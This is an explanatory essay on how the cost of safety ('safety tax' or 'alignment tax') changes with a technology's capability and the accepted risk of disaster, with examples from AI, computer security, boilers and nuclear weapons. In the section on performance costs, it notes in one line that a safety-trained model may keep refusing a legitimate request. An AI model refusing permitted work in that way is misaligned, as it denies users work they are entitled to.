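# How the cost of keeping a technology safe depends on its power and on the confidence wanted

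## What does the cost of safety mean here?

Many technologies can cause serious harm, and keeping them safe takes money, labour and time. The amount depends on how powerful the technology is and how low people want the risk to be. Researchers who study this relationship, most of them with artificial intelligence in mind, often call the cost of safety a tax. The tax is whatever developers give up to make a technology safe, compared with building it with no regard for safety.

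Fire safety in buildings is a simple example. As builders learn to put up larger buildings, a single fire threatens more people, so part of the money goes into fire-resistant materials, protected stairwells and sprinklers. The share needed depends on the size of the building and on how rare the owners want a deadly fire to be. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), the philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt treats fire-resistant materials as a nearly complete solution, since they keep working at little extra cost in much larger buildings. He contrasts this with computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes for attack.

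### Capability, safety investment and the tax

Capability (C) is how powerful a technology is. Floor space might measure it for buildings and test scores for AI, but dividing dollars of safety spending by floor space doesn't give a meaningful percentage. Cotton-Barratt therefore measures capability by inputs, as the total investment, in dollars or researcher-months, that would normally be needed to reach a given level. Safety investment (S) is the total spent on safety, in the same units, and the safety tax is S divided by C. If builders have put 100 million dollars into making buildings larger and 10 million into keeping them from burning, the tax is 10 percent. A safety tax function gives the tax needed at each level of capability.

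Because C and S are running totals, the safety tax responds slowly to a change in spending. Suppose an industry has spent 900 million dollars on capability and nothing on safety, and then starts spending 10 dollars on safety for every 100 it spends on capability. After it spends another 100 million on capability, S is 10 million and C is 1,000 million. Its safety tax is then 1 percent, although its current safety spending is 10 percent of its capability spending.

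The definition includes the word "normally" because the danger comes from what the technology can do, not from what a particular firm paid for it. A firm that copies a rival's design might spend 20 million dollars to reach a level that normally takes 100 million, but its capability still counts as 100 million.

### Risk limits and hazard rates

Whether a given tax is high enough depends on the risk limit, which is the highest probability or hazard rate of disaster that people accept. A stricter limit requires more confidence in safety and usually more investment. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve, called a risk contour, for each limit and deliberately leaves open what a particular level of risk means. Anyone who applies the idea has to decide which disaster counts, over what period, and whether the limit covers one company or all of them.

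AI companies have often left such limits vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the companies on safety, found that the frameworks of five leading developers "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month as an example, according to the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan models such caps as limits on the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet.

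To turn a hazard rate into a probability, cut the period into short intervals. In an interval of length dt, the chance of disaster is about λ dt, where λ is the hazard rate, and the chance of getting through safely is about 1 − λ dt. Surviving the whole period means surviving every interval in turn. The product of all those survival chances approaches e^(−H) as the intervals shrink, where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the period. So:

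P = 1 − e^(−H)

At a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Adding twelve monthly chances of 1 percent would give 12 percent, which is slightly too high because a disaster can first happen in a later month only if none happened earlier.

| Hazard rate per month | Duration | Cumulative hazard H | Probability of disaster |
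|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 year | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 1 year | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 5 years | 0.60 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 10 years | 1.20 | 70% |
| 1.20 | 1 month | 1.20 | 70% |

The hazard rate in the last row can exceed 1 because it is a rate rather than a probability. In Gan's scenario of unregulated AI development, the monthly hazard begins at 0.0047 and reaches 1.20 eighteen months later. Those values follow from the AI Futures Project's judgment that the whole period carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, well above the medians of 5 to 10 percent that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. Solving the formula for cumulative hazard gives H = −ln(1 − P), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

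A cap on the monthly hazard is different from a cap on the total probability of disaster. A 10 percent cap on the total probability allows a cumulative hazard of about 0.105, which a technology with a hazard of 0.01 a month reaches in ten and a half months. The total probability also depends on the number of companies. If three companies each have a hazard of 0.01 a month, their hazards add to 0.03 a month, and the chance that at least one causes a disaster within a year is about 30 percent.

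### Four costs behind one word

In writing about AI, "alignment" means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, and "alignment tax" is the older name for what this costs. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum for AI safety, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developer time, extra computing power and decreased performance as well as money. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then head of the safety team at OpenAI, divided the cost into three parts. The performance tax is the ability a system loses, the development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, and the time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. The development tax is worth splitting again, because the cost of one-time research behaves differently from costs that recur with every use.

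Some of the cost of safety is **one-off research**, such as inventing a fire-resistant material. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. He thought most of that effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. For a model that cost ten times as much to develop, the same work would come to 0.5 to 2 percent. But the share may not fall that far in practice, because Leike expected larger models to get larger safety teams, since more money is at stake.

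**Running costs.** Sprinklers need maintenance in every building, and a second AI system that checks the first one's answers uses electricity for each check. Cotton-Barratt's S includes both these costs and the cost of research. He admits in a footnote that this is messy, because the total depends on how much of each a developer does, but he expects the two to rise and fall together closely enough for practical purposes.

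An average can also hide where running costs fall. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) considers a safety measure that makes an action 100 times as expensive but applies to only 0.1 percent of actions, so the tax across the whole system is roughly 10 percent. A developer can keep the tax this low only by identifying the dangerous actions in advance or by designing the work so that the dangerous part stays small.

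**Lost performance.** Suppose safety training lowers a model's performance on some task from Z to Z′. Leike proposes to measure the loss by how much extra inference compute, the computing power that runs a finished model, would bring the safer model back up to Z. If it takes T percent more, the tax is T percent. A developer who always has to generate two answers and keep the better one uses twice the compute, which is a 100 percent tax. (Leike also puts the cost of taking the best of four answers on a tenth of all tasks at 40 percent. By his own definition it should be 30 percent, since the original model had to produce one of the four answers anyway.)

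This measure puts a price on lost ability. Machine-learning papers usually report only the drop in test score. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the score on a general evaluation before safety training minus the score afterwards, and *SAVeR²* (2026) uses "safety tax" for a drop in reasoning performance. A three-point loss on a test can't be included in S until someone converts it into money or compute, so "performance cost" is a clearer name for it. The conversion also has limits, because extra compute may not restore the lost ability. For example, a model that has learned to refuse a legitimate request may refuse again when asked a second time.

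The performance cost can also be negative. According to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a model of similar size without alignment training, because a model trained only to continue text is not trained to help.

**Delay.** Leike's team took about nine months to put GPT-3 through alignment training, and he estimated that the same process would later take three months because the team could reuse its data and code. He did not expect the shorter time to last, because more capable models would need new training methods for tasks that people struggle to judge, and the infrastructure for those methods was still under development.

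How much a month of delay matters depends on the competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already separated performance, cost and date in a similar way. He describes a race in which the first system past some threshold takes control of the future. A project whose system is twice as capable and costs half as much, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses that race. If AI systems instead take over the economy gradually over several decades, he thinks the date hardly matters and that performance and cost decide the outcome.

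A very high tax can be affordable if it applies to a small expense. Leike considers AI systems that do the alignment research for the next generation of AI. If this research would cost 1 percent of the new system's development budget without a performance tax, a 1,000 percent tax would add 10 percent of the budget, for a total of 11 percent. According to Leike, a company selling answers to customers might not survive even a 10 percent tax, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. His calculation assumes that the performance tax stays about level from one generation to the next. If it rises each time, the costs compound.

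### Where the idea came from

The earliest well-known statement of this cost measured it in time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an entry on the website Arbital whose full text is on the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. He estimated that the careful project would take at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore take at least three years if the other project took two, and at least twelve if the other took ten.

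Yudkowsky supports the figure mostly by analogy. He writes that a space probe nobody can repair after launch needs extraordinary checking, and that NASA has produced almost bug-free software at 100 times the cost per line. He gives no sources for these comparisons. A stronger argument is that engineers who do not know which component will fail have to strengthen all of them, and most of that work turns out to have been unnecessary. His comparison also uses a very lenient risk limit, requiring only a 25 percent chance of success, so his minimum is of little use for estimating what a strict limit would require.

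*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularising the term. In a talk that the EA Forum dates to April 2020, Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. People can find ways to pay it, for instance by persuading developers or helping them coordinate so that they pay together. Or researchers can reduce it, by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. In terms of S and C, paying the tax raises the safety investment that developers actually make, and reducing it lowers the investment that a given risk limit requires.

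Experimenters then used the term more narrowly, for the performance a model loses when it is aligned. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this loss to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. Usage still varies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both lost capability and the complexity of implementing a method. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, prefers "alignment burden" for the resources a method needs to bring a model of given capability to a fixed safety target. Fixing the target matters because one method may preserve more performance than another simply by achieving less safety.

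### Needed, worth paying and paid

Suppose that a technology with a capability of 100 needs a safety investment of 30 to stay within a 1 percent risk of disaster. That is a claim about engineering, and it could be true even if nobody were willing to spend the 30. Whether the 30 is worth spending depends on how much good the technology does and how bad the disaster would be. A society might spend the full 30, accept a 2 percent risk for less money, or stop at a lower capability. A claim about what developers will spend is a prediction about their behaviour. If they spend 5, the contour through a 5 percent tax gives the risk, and Cotton-Barratt suggests reading his curves this way to see how much danger an expected level of spending would leave.

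Gan deals mostly with the requirement. He calculates how much safety research a cap on the hazard requires and what customers lose as a result, but he declines to convert lost services and risk into a common unit. He points to work by the economist Charles Jones on how much risk to accept in exchange for growth and how much to spend on lowering that risk. Leike compares the requirement with what people could raise. If a permanent solution to alignment costs X dollars and humanity could raise Y dollars in time, success depends on Y exceeding X, even if the solution is worth many times X.

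Actual spending is therefore poor evidence of what safety requires, especially when companies that spend more fall behind their competitors. In a 2026 open letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Companies do sometimes slow down on their own. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after its model Astra proved extremely good at hacking. The year before, OpenAI's safety framework had said that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

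## How does the cost change as a technology grows more powerful?

People describe the cost of keeping an increasingly powerful technology safe in two ways that seem to conflict. Talking about solving a safety problem implies that the spending can stop once somebody finds the answer, while talking about paying a safety tax implies that a steady share of the budget will always go to safety. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt covers both cases by letting the tax vary with the technology's capability. As capability grows, the tax falls towards zero for a solved problem and stays level for one that needs a steady share of the budget.

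### Once-and-done and ongoing problems

The solution to a once-and-done problem costs very little to apply compared with the total cost of the technology. Cotton-Barratt's examples include fire-resistant building materials and error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over a noisy line. The sender adds extra digits that depend on the rest of the message, and the receiver uses them to find and correct mistakes. Once mathematicians worked out how to construct good codes, engineers could keep using them in later generations of equipment.

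Ongoing problems such as computer security come back in new forms as the technology advances. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes attackers and defenders racing to find vulnerabilities, whose number grows with the size and complexity of the system. Software makers can slow that growth by checking for common errors before releasing a product, but they can't stop it.

In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft's products. Early the next year the company ordered 8,500 engineers to stop writing new code and search existing Windows code for flaws, as Fisher reported in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (2002). Five years later, *What security push?*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, said the company seemed to think it had solved the problem. Serious flaws were still turning up in software written under the new rules,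 and one closely resembled a flaw Microsoft had known about for years. The code had also kept growing, which gave new flaws more places to appear. The post acknowledged that code quality had improved, and a later update included a Microsoft employee's reply that security training had continued.

Most problems mix clean solutions with ongoing costs, including both of Cotton-Barratt's main examples. Error-correcting codes always take up a little of the line's capacity, so their cost never reaches zero. Although computer security as a whole needs ongoing work, particular vulnerabilities often have clean solutions.

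Google's Android operating system shows how a good solution to one kind of flaw can leave a wider security problem in place. Memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, caused 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024, according to Google (2024). The share fell as developers wrote more of their new code in languages such as Rust, which rule out most of these errors automatically. Google (2025) put it below 20 percent for the first time. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, so the drop in share wasn't only due to a rise in other vulnerabilities. But more than 80 percent of the remaining vulnerabilities have other causes, and a safer language does much less to prevent those.

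Clean solutions can also create more work later. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) describes how new settings in compilers, the programs that turn source code into working software, protected ordinary developers against whole classes of attack. The company had to add more protections as attacks changed. In the same collection, the security researcher James Forshaw writes that exploitable bugs are harder to find than 20 years earlier, "and yet there are more places to look". One reason is that a security improvement usually makes the system more complex.

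Spending figures give little indication of how fast such a requirement grows. *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* (2024), a survey of 1,350 organisations by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that information security took 9 percent of IT investment in 2023, up from 7.1 percent a year earlier. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026) gives 5.8 percent for another group of organisations, although the same survey's figures for spending as a share of revenue imply about 19 percent. These are shares of what the technology's users spend each year, whereas the safety tax compares running totals. They also reflect what organisations chose to spend. The European increase could come from a harder problem, new legal duties or an attempt to make up for earlier neglect.

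### Drawing the curve

The simplest graph plots the required safety investment against the technology's capability. If the safety problem can be solved once and for all, the line rises until someone finds the solution and then goes flat, while for an ongoing problem it keeps rising.

When both axes measure inputs, a constant tax is a constant ratio between them. Cotton-Barratt finds two faults with this graph. If both axes have the same scale, a line through the middle means spending as much on safety as on capability, and there is no reason to assume that taxes will be anywhere near 100 percent. The graph is also hard to read for a technology whose total investment grows a thousandfold, because the early years shrink into a corner.

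He therefore switches to logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the amount by ten. A 10 percent tax means an S of 10 when C is 100, an S of 100 when C is 1,000 and an S of 1,000 when C is 10,000. On these axes, the three points lie on a straight line at 45 degrees. Any other constant tax t gives a parallel line, because S = tC becomes log S = log C + log t.

Finally, he puts the tax on the vertical axis, which turns the diagonals into horizontal lines. The curve's height is now the required tax. If the curve stays below the 10 percent line, developers who have paid a 10 percent tax from the beginning will always have spent enough to stay within the risk limit the curve assumes.

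### Three invented technologies

The table compares the safety investment needed for three hypothetical technologies, with the tax in brackets. All amounts are in millions of dollars. The first technology has a one-off safety cost of 50. The second has the same one-off cost plus a running cost of 2 percent of C. The third has an ongoing problem that requires an investment of S = 0.05 × C^1.2.

| Capability C | One-off cost of 50 | 50 plus 2 percent of C | 0.05 × C^1.2 |
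|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 (50%) | 52 (52%) | 13 (13%) |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 70 (7%) | 199 (20%) |
| 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 250 (2.5%) | 3,155 (32%) |

The ongoing problem is the cheapest of the three at a capability of 100 but by far the most expensive at 10,000. Its cost overtakes the one-off cost at a capability of about 316, where both technologies need an investment of 50. Comparing the technologies only at an early stage would therefore give the wrong order for later stages.

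The one-off cost remains at a capability of 10,000, but developers have spread it over a hundred times as much investment. In the second technology, the running cost gradually becomes most of the total, rising from 2 of the 52 at the start to 200 of the 250 at the end, while the tax falls towards 2 percent but never reaches it.

For the third technology, the exponent matters most. If S = a × C^b, the tax is a × C^(b − 1). When b is 1.2, every tenfold increase in capability multiplies the tax by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. When b is 1, the tax stays level. When b is between 0 and 1, the required investment keeps rising with capability but the tax falls. For example, S = 5 × √C gives an investment of 50 at a capability of 100 and 500 at 10,000, so the tax drops from 50 percent to 5 percent. A problem can therefore be ongoing, in the sense that it never stops requiring new work, without the tax rising.

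### Why new spending can exceed the tax

The tax is a ratio of running totals, so it can obscure how much safety work developers need at a particular moment. For the third technology, each extra unit of capability requires extra safety investment equal to the derivative of S, which is 1.2 times the tax. At a capability of 1,000, the tax is 20 percent, but the next 100 units of capability require about 24 units of safety investment.

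The difference is much larger when the required tax rises quickly. Suppose that a technology needs a tax of 5 percent at a capability of 1,000 and 20 percent at 1,200. The required safety investment goes from 50 to 240, so developers have to spend 190 on safety while they spend 200 on capability. Safety takes 49 percent of their new spending, although the cumulative tax only reaches 20 percent. In general, if capability rises from C₁ to C₂ and the required tax from t₁ to t₂:

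new safety spending / new capability spending = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × C₁ / (C₂ − C₁)

The second part of the formula is the cost of catching up. The higher tax applies to all of C, including the 1,000 that developers built up when a 5 percent tax was enough.

Suppose a lucky discovery takes developers from 1,000 to 1,200 overnight at almost no cost. They still need to spend another 190 on safety. If their whole budget is 20 a month, they have to put all of it into safety for nine and a half months. During that time, the risk stays above the limit unless they hold back the new system. Cotton-Barratt warns about this kind of case, saying that just after a large jump, almost all additional work may have to go to safety for a while.

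Microsoft's halt in 2002 had a similar pattern. In Dark Reading's interview *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up*, Microsoft's Steve Lipner recalled that the company shut down the Windows division to do nothing but security. Fisher reports that the halt was supposed to last a month and took nearly two. Microsoft's security effort cost more than 100 million dollars over six months, mostly because of the halt, while the company took in over 7.2 billion dollars in a single quarter. So security took almost all of the Windows engineers' time during the halt but only a small part of the company's money. Microsoft was fixing flaws in existing code rather than responding to a sudden gain in capability, but in both cases developers are spending resources on safety work for capability they already have.

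### Four features of a difficult curve

Developers may fail to meet a requirement they could afford, because each would like the others to pay. Cotton-Barratt lists four features of the curve that affect how hard it would be for them to coordinate, in what he guesses is their order of importance.

He ranks the height of the tax's peak first. If the tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, keeping up with it should be fairly easy. If safety at some point needs 1,000 times as much investment as capability, developers would need extraordinary cooperation.

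How suddenly the tax rises to its peak also matters. A gradual rise gives people time to agree on the spending and train safety researchers, while a sharp one leads to the kind of catching up described above.

His next concern is how long the peak lasts, since people may accept a heavy burden more readily if they expect it to end. He ranks the long-run level last, but it still matters because competitors eventually have time to undercut one another, and a company that skips even a small permanent cost gains an advantage every year.

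The graph's horizontal axis measures capability, not time, so how suddenly a peak arrives and how long it lasts depend on how fast capability grows. A peak that stretches from a capability of 1,000 to 2,000 lasts about seven years if capability grows by 10 percent a year, but one year if capability doubles every year. Two technologies with identical curves could therefore be very different to manage.

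The required investment can also keep rising after the tax has peaked. The second invented technology has its highest tax in the table, 52 percent, when the required investment is only 52. At a capability of 10,000, the tax has fallen to 2.5 percent but the required investment has risen to 250. Focusing on the peak tax makes sense if the difficulty depends on the share of an industry's effort that goes to safety. It makes less sense if the obstacle is a fixed supply of something, such as qualified safety researchers.

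### Why expect a peak and a long-run level?

Cotton-Barratt reasons backwards from a mature technology, meaning one that people have nothing important left to learn about building better or making safer. From then on, he argues, developers only have to apply the best methods, so the tax stays constant at its long-run level. At some earlier stage the tax may be higher, because developers still have to pay for safety research as well as the safety measures themselves. A technology that is still too weak to hurt anyone needs hardly any safety work. If the tax begins near zero, rises above its long-run level and later settles down to it, there has to be a peak in between.

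The first invented technology needs a small correction to fit this argument. A fixed cost of 50 would mean a tax of 5,000 percent at a capability of 1, when the technology is presumably harmless. If the danger begins only at a capability of 100, the tax is zero below that point, jumps to 50 percent there and then declines. If the argument is right, the third technology's formula must eventually fail, because a cost of 0.05 × C^1.2 means a tax that grows without limit, passing 100 percent at a capability of 3.2 million.

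Maturity implies a constant tax only if the cost of known safety measures grows in proportion to the technology. That assumption is plausible for sprinklers, because twice as much floor space needs roughly twice as many. It would be wrong for a technology in which every system has to be checked against every other. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 100 systems form 4,950, so the cost per system rises elevenfold even though there is nothing new to discover.

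Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the tax may never rise above its long-run level. He thinks this is most likely if safety research finishes before research on how to build the technology efficiently. Suppose that safety research is complete, and that safety measures cost 5 percent of what developers spend on building. While 60 of every 100 dollars of capability spending go to research and 40 to building, safety measures cost 2 dollars. Once capability research ends and all 100 dollars go to building, they cost 5 dollars. The tax therefore rises from 2 percent towards its long-run level of 5 percent without ever exceeding it.

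The tax could also peak several times as the technology passes from one regime to another. Suppose that the second invented technology changes so much at a capability of 5,000 that it needs another one-off investment of 500. The tax jumps from 3 percent to 13 percent and then declines again. This investment is ten times as large as the first, but the peak is much lower than the original 52 percent because the industry has grown. Microsoft went through a change of regime when it moved from selling packaged software to running cloud services. According to Microsoft, it then had to operate its software securely as well as write it securely, and new kinds of vulnerability appeared. However, the company could build on tools it already had.

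The levels of power at which the cost peaks depend on which discoveries researchers make and in what order. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects the highest peak for AI to come sometime after systems have overtaken humans.

### Does computer security have a peak?

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives a way to test the argument. It models what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws in the same software, and notes that better automated tools have the same effect as more effort.

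Suppose that the software has N vulnerabilities. Attackers find A of them and defenders find and repair D, each side searching at random. A flaw that attackers find is useful to them only if the defenders have missed it, and the chance of that is (N − D)/N. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is:

A × (N − D) / N

If N is 10 and defenders will accept one usable flaw on average, setting the formula equal to 1 and solving for D gives D = 10 × (1 − 1/A). Here the attackers' effort, A, represents capability and the defenders' effort, D, represents safety investment, so the ratio of D to A is a kind of safety tax.

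| Attackers' effort A | Defenders' effort needed D | Ratio of D to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 250% |
| 5 | 8 | 160% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 9 | 9% |

The ratio rises steeply, peaks at 250 percent and then falls towards zero. At first, attackers and defenders have each found only a few flaws, and mostly different ones, so defenders have to repair many flaws to block each one that attackers know about. Later, defenders have repaired nearly every flaw, and extra effort gains the attackers nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in a model of armies attacking along a border, where defenders with enough troops can cover every gap.

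The decline depends on the assumption that nobody adds new vulnerabilities during the period. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes the number of vulnerabilities as finite "for any fixed system", but software rarely stays the same. If the software instead grows with the attackers' effort, so that there are always five vulnerabilities for each unit of A, the ratio is 5 × (1 − 1/A). It is still 250 percent when A is 2, but it rises to 450 percent when A is 10 and 495 percent when A is 100. The tax no longer peaks and instead keeps rising toward its long-run level of 500 percent.

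Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most of their vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear. They add that defenders could benefit if both sides use similar automated tools, because the two sides would then be more likely to find the same flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have also found. On this evidence, a peak in computer security is likely for software that has stopped changing but uncertain for software that keeps growing.

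### Weaknesses in the model

Cotton-Barratt concedes several weaknesses. One is that the required tax can change with the mixture of research and running costs. Suppose that safety research costs 50 and that safety measures add 2 percent to the cost of building. Developers who reach a capability of 1,000 by spending 900 on research and 100 on building need a safety investment of 52. Developers who spend 100 on research and 900 on building need 68. The tax is 5.2 percent in the first case and 6.8 percent in the second, although C is the same. A single curve works only if most developers divide their spending between research and building in a similar way.

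Another weakness is that neither capability nor safety is a single number. A technology can improve in one respect and not in another, and old safety work may lose its value when developers change their approach. Microsoft based its rules for secure development on Windows. Teams working on other products complained that the rules didn't suit them, and Microsoft later had to revise the rules for cloud services. If half of a safety investment of 200 no longer applies to the newest systems, the running total is still 200, but the protection is closer to what 100 would normally provide.

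Risk also depends on where developers spend the money. Ozzie Gooen argues in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* that AI developers could get most of the available safety benefit by concentrating spending on a few dangerous tasks. If so, two companies with the same S could face very different risks.

Developers can stop at any point on a smooth curve only if capability grows in small steps. If it comes in large steps, there may be no level between 1,000 and 2,000. Developers who would like to pause at 1,500 while safety work catches up would then have to stay at 1,000 or prepare for 2,000 without having studied anything in between. Cotton-Barratt adds that some safety work may be possible only after a technology has reached a certain level, and that some of it takes time to think through. So developers who need 190 units of safety work after a sudden jump might not finish any sooner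 if they doubled their budget.

The most advanced developers may need a stricter standard than the rest. A similar divide already exists in computer security, where *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* contrasts companies that pay for the newest defences with "trailing-edge" organisations. Cotton-Barratt considers drawing two curves, one for leaders and one for everyone else, but he thinks the difference is a matter of degree. A system far ahead of its rivals may be more dangerous, or less, than an equally powerful system just ahead of them. The tax needed at a capability of 1,000 could then depend on whether the nearest competitor has reached 990 or 300.

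## How do the underlying discoveries shape the cost?

The shape of a safety tax function depends on what there is to discover. If a cheap safeguard exists and researchers find it early, the tax can stay low at every level of capability. If they find it late, or if only expensive safeguards exist, the tax for the same technology is much higher. People can influence the curve by choosing what to look for first, but the solutions that exist limit how much they can change it.

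How much work a safeguard takes depends on the problem itself, as vaccines show. The smallpox vaccine kept working until the disease was gone, while flu vaccines need updating almost every year because the virus keeps changing. This difference comes mainly from the viruses, and more money for flu research would not necessarily have removed it. Some dangers may have no good safeguard at all. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that this could be true of nuclear weapons, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable to them.

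### The same discoveries in a different order

Suppose an industry builds steam boilers, and its engineers will eventually make two discoveries. One is a high-pressure design, which is more powerful but more likely to explode. The other is a relief valve, which lets steam out before the pressure gets too high.

Until the engineers have the valve, they rely on inspections. Over a boiler's lifetime, inspections cost $2 per $100 spent on low-pressure boilers and $30 per $100 spent on high-pressure ones. Inventing the valve costs $10 million. After that, fitting valves costs $3 per $100 spent on new boilers of either kind, and those boilers need no inspections. The high-pressure design always arrives at a capability of $300 million. The table shows the safety investment needed, in millions of dollars, if the valve arrives before the high-pressure design or after it.

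| Capability C | Valve invented at 200 | Valve invented at 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 (7%) | 4 (2%) |
| 300 | 17 (5.7%) | 6 (2%) |
| 500 | 23 (4.6%) | 76 (15.2%) |
| 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | 91 (9.1%) |
| 10,000 | 308 (3.1%) | 361 (3.6%) |

The order of the discoveries changes the tax's peak but not its long-run level. The tax peaks at 7 percent if the valve comes first and at 15.2 percent if it comes second, and it approaches 3 percent in the long run in both cases. The valve costs the same either way, but an industry that gets it second spends 60 million on inspecting high-pressure boilers while it waits, which raises the peak. Up to a capability of 300, the industry that postpones the valve appears thriftier.

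Bostrom recommends trying to influence this order by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, a policy he calls differential technological development. The policy makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because they can still get the safeguard first or at least shorten the wait for it. In the boiler example, every extra 100 million of capability between the new design and the valve adds 27 million to the safety bill. Bostrom doesn't think the policy is enough where destruction keeps its advantage over protection even once the technology is mature.

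### Safety work that can't be done early

Engineers can invent the valve first only if they can design and test it without a high-pressure boiler. Otherwise they have to wait for the new design. In Bostrom's account of nuclear testing, scientists could assess one danger beforehand but discovered another only by setting off a bomb.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might conceivably set off a reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, or 8 million at most, but it released 15 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other form. Radioactive fallout poisoned people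 on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Other safety work can start early but takes a long time, because each step depends on the one before. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Suppose that capability doubles every year and that safety research has five stages, each of which takes at least a year. If the research begins when capability is at 1,000, capability will have reached at least 32,000 by the time it ends, however many people work on it. Developers then have to start the research sooner or hold the technology back, and if they hold it back, much of the cost of safety is delay.

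The philosopher Toby Ord was less certain about serial depth than about the other considerations in his essay. The examples he knew from business involved lead times of a couple of years at most, and he thought starting very early could mean working on the wrong problem.

### Safeguards that stop working

A change in technology can also undo a safeguard that people have already paid for. During the Cold War, missile submarines made a surprise nuclear attack less tempting, because the attacker couldn't expect to find and destroy them all. Bostrom points out that an easy way to track submarines would have removed this protection. The alternatives to submarines were worse. For a time, the United States kept nuclear bombers constantly in the air, which was very expensive and made accidents more likely. A large arsenal of missiles in hardened silos could have survived an attack, but it would also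 have threatened the other side with a first strike.

Replacing a lost safeguard can raise the tax sharply. Suppose the boiler industry has reached a capability of 1,000 with a safety investment of 38, and then adopts a design in which the pressure rises too fast for the valves. If a new safeguard costs 100, the total investment rises to 138 and the tax from 3.8 to 13.8 percent. An industry can reduce this danger by investing in knowledge that isn't tied to one design, such as how to test boilers or investigate explosions.

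### The urn of inventions

In the boiler example, inspections were a costly but workable substitute for the valve. A discovery would be far more dangerous if it left no affordable substitute. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial discoveries, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

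His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. He suggests that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless they greatly strengthen policing or global governance. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

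Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass were enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people today.

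Bostrom describes a safeguard in which everyone is constantly under surveillance. People would wear cameras and microphones, software would flag suspicious behaviour, and officers would intervene. He estimates that if this cost 140 dollars per person per year, it would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about 1.1 trillion dollars a year. If the research behind the discovery had cost 100 million dollars, one year of surveillance would cost about 11,000 times as much, a safety tax of more than a million percent. Such a system could also help a despotic government stay in power, which might be a greater harm than the expense.

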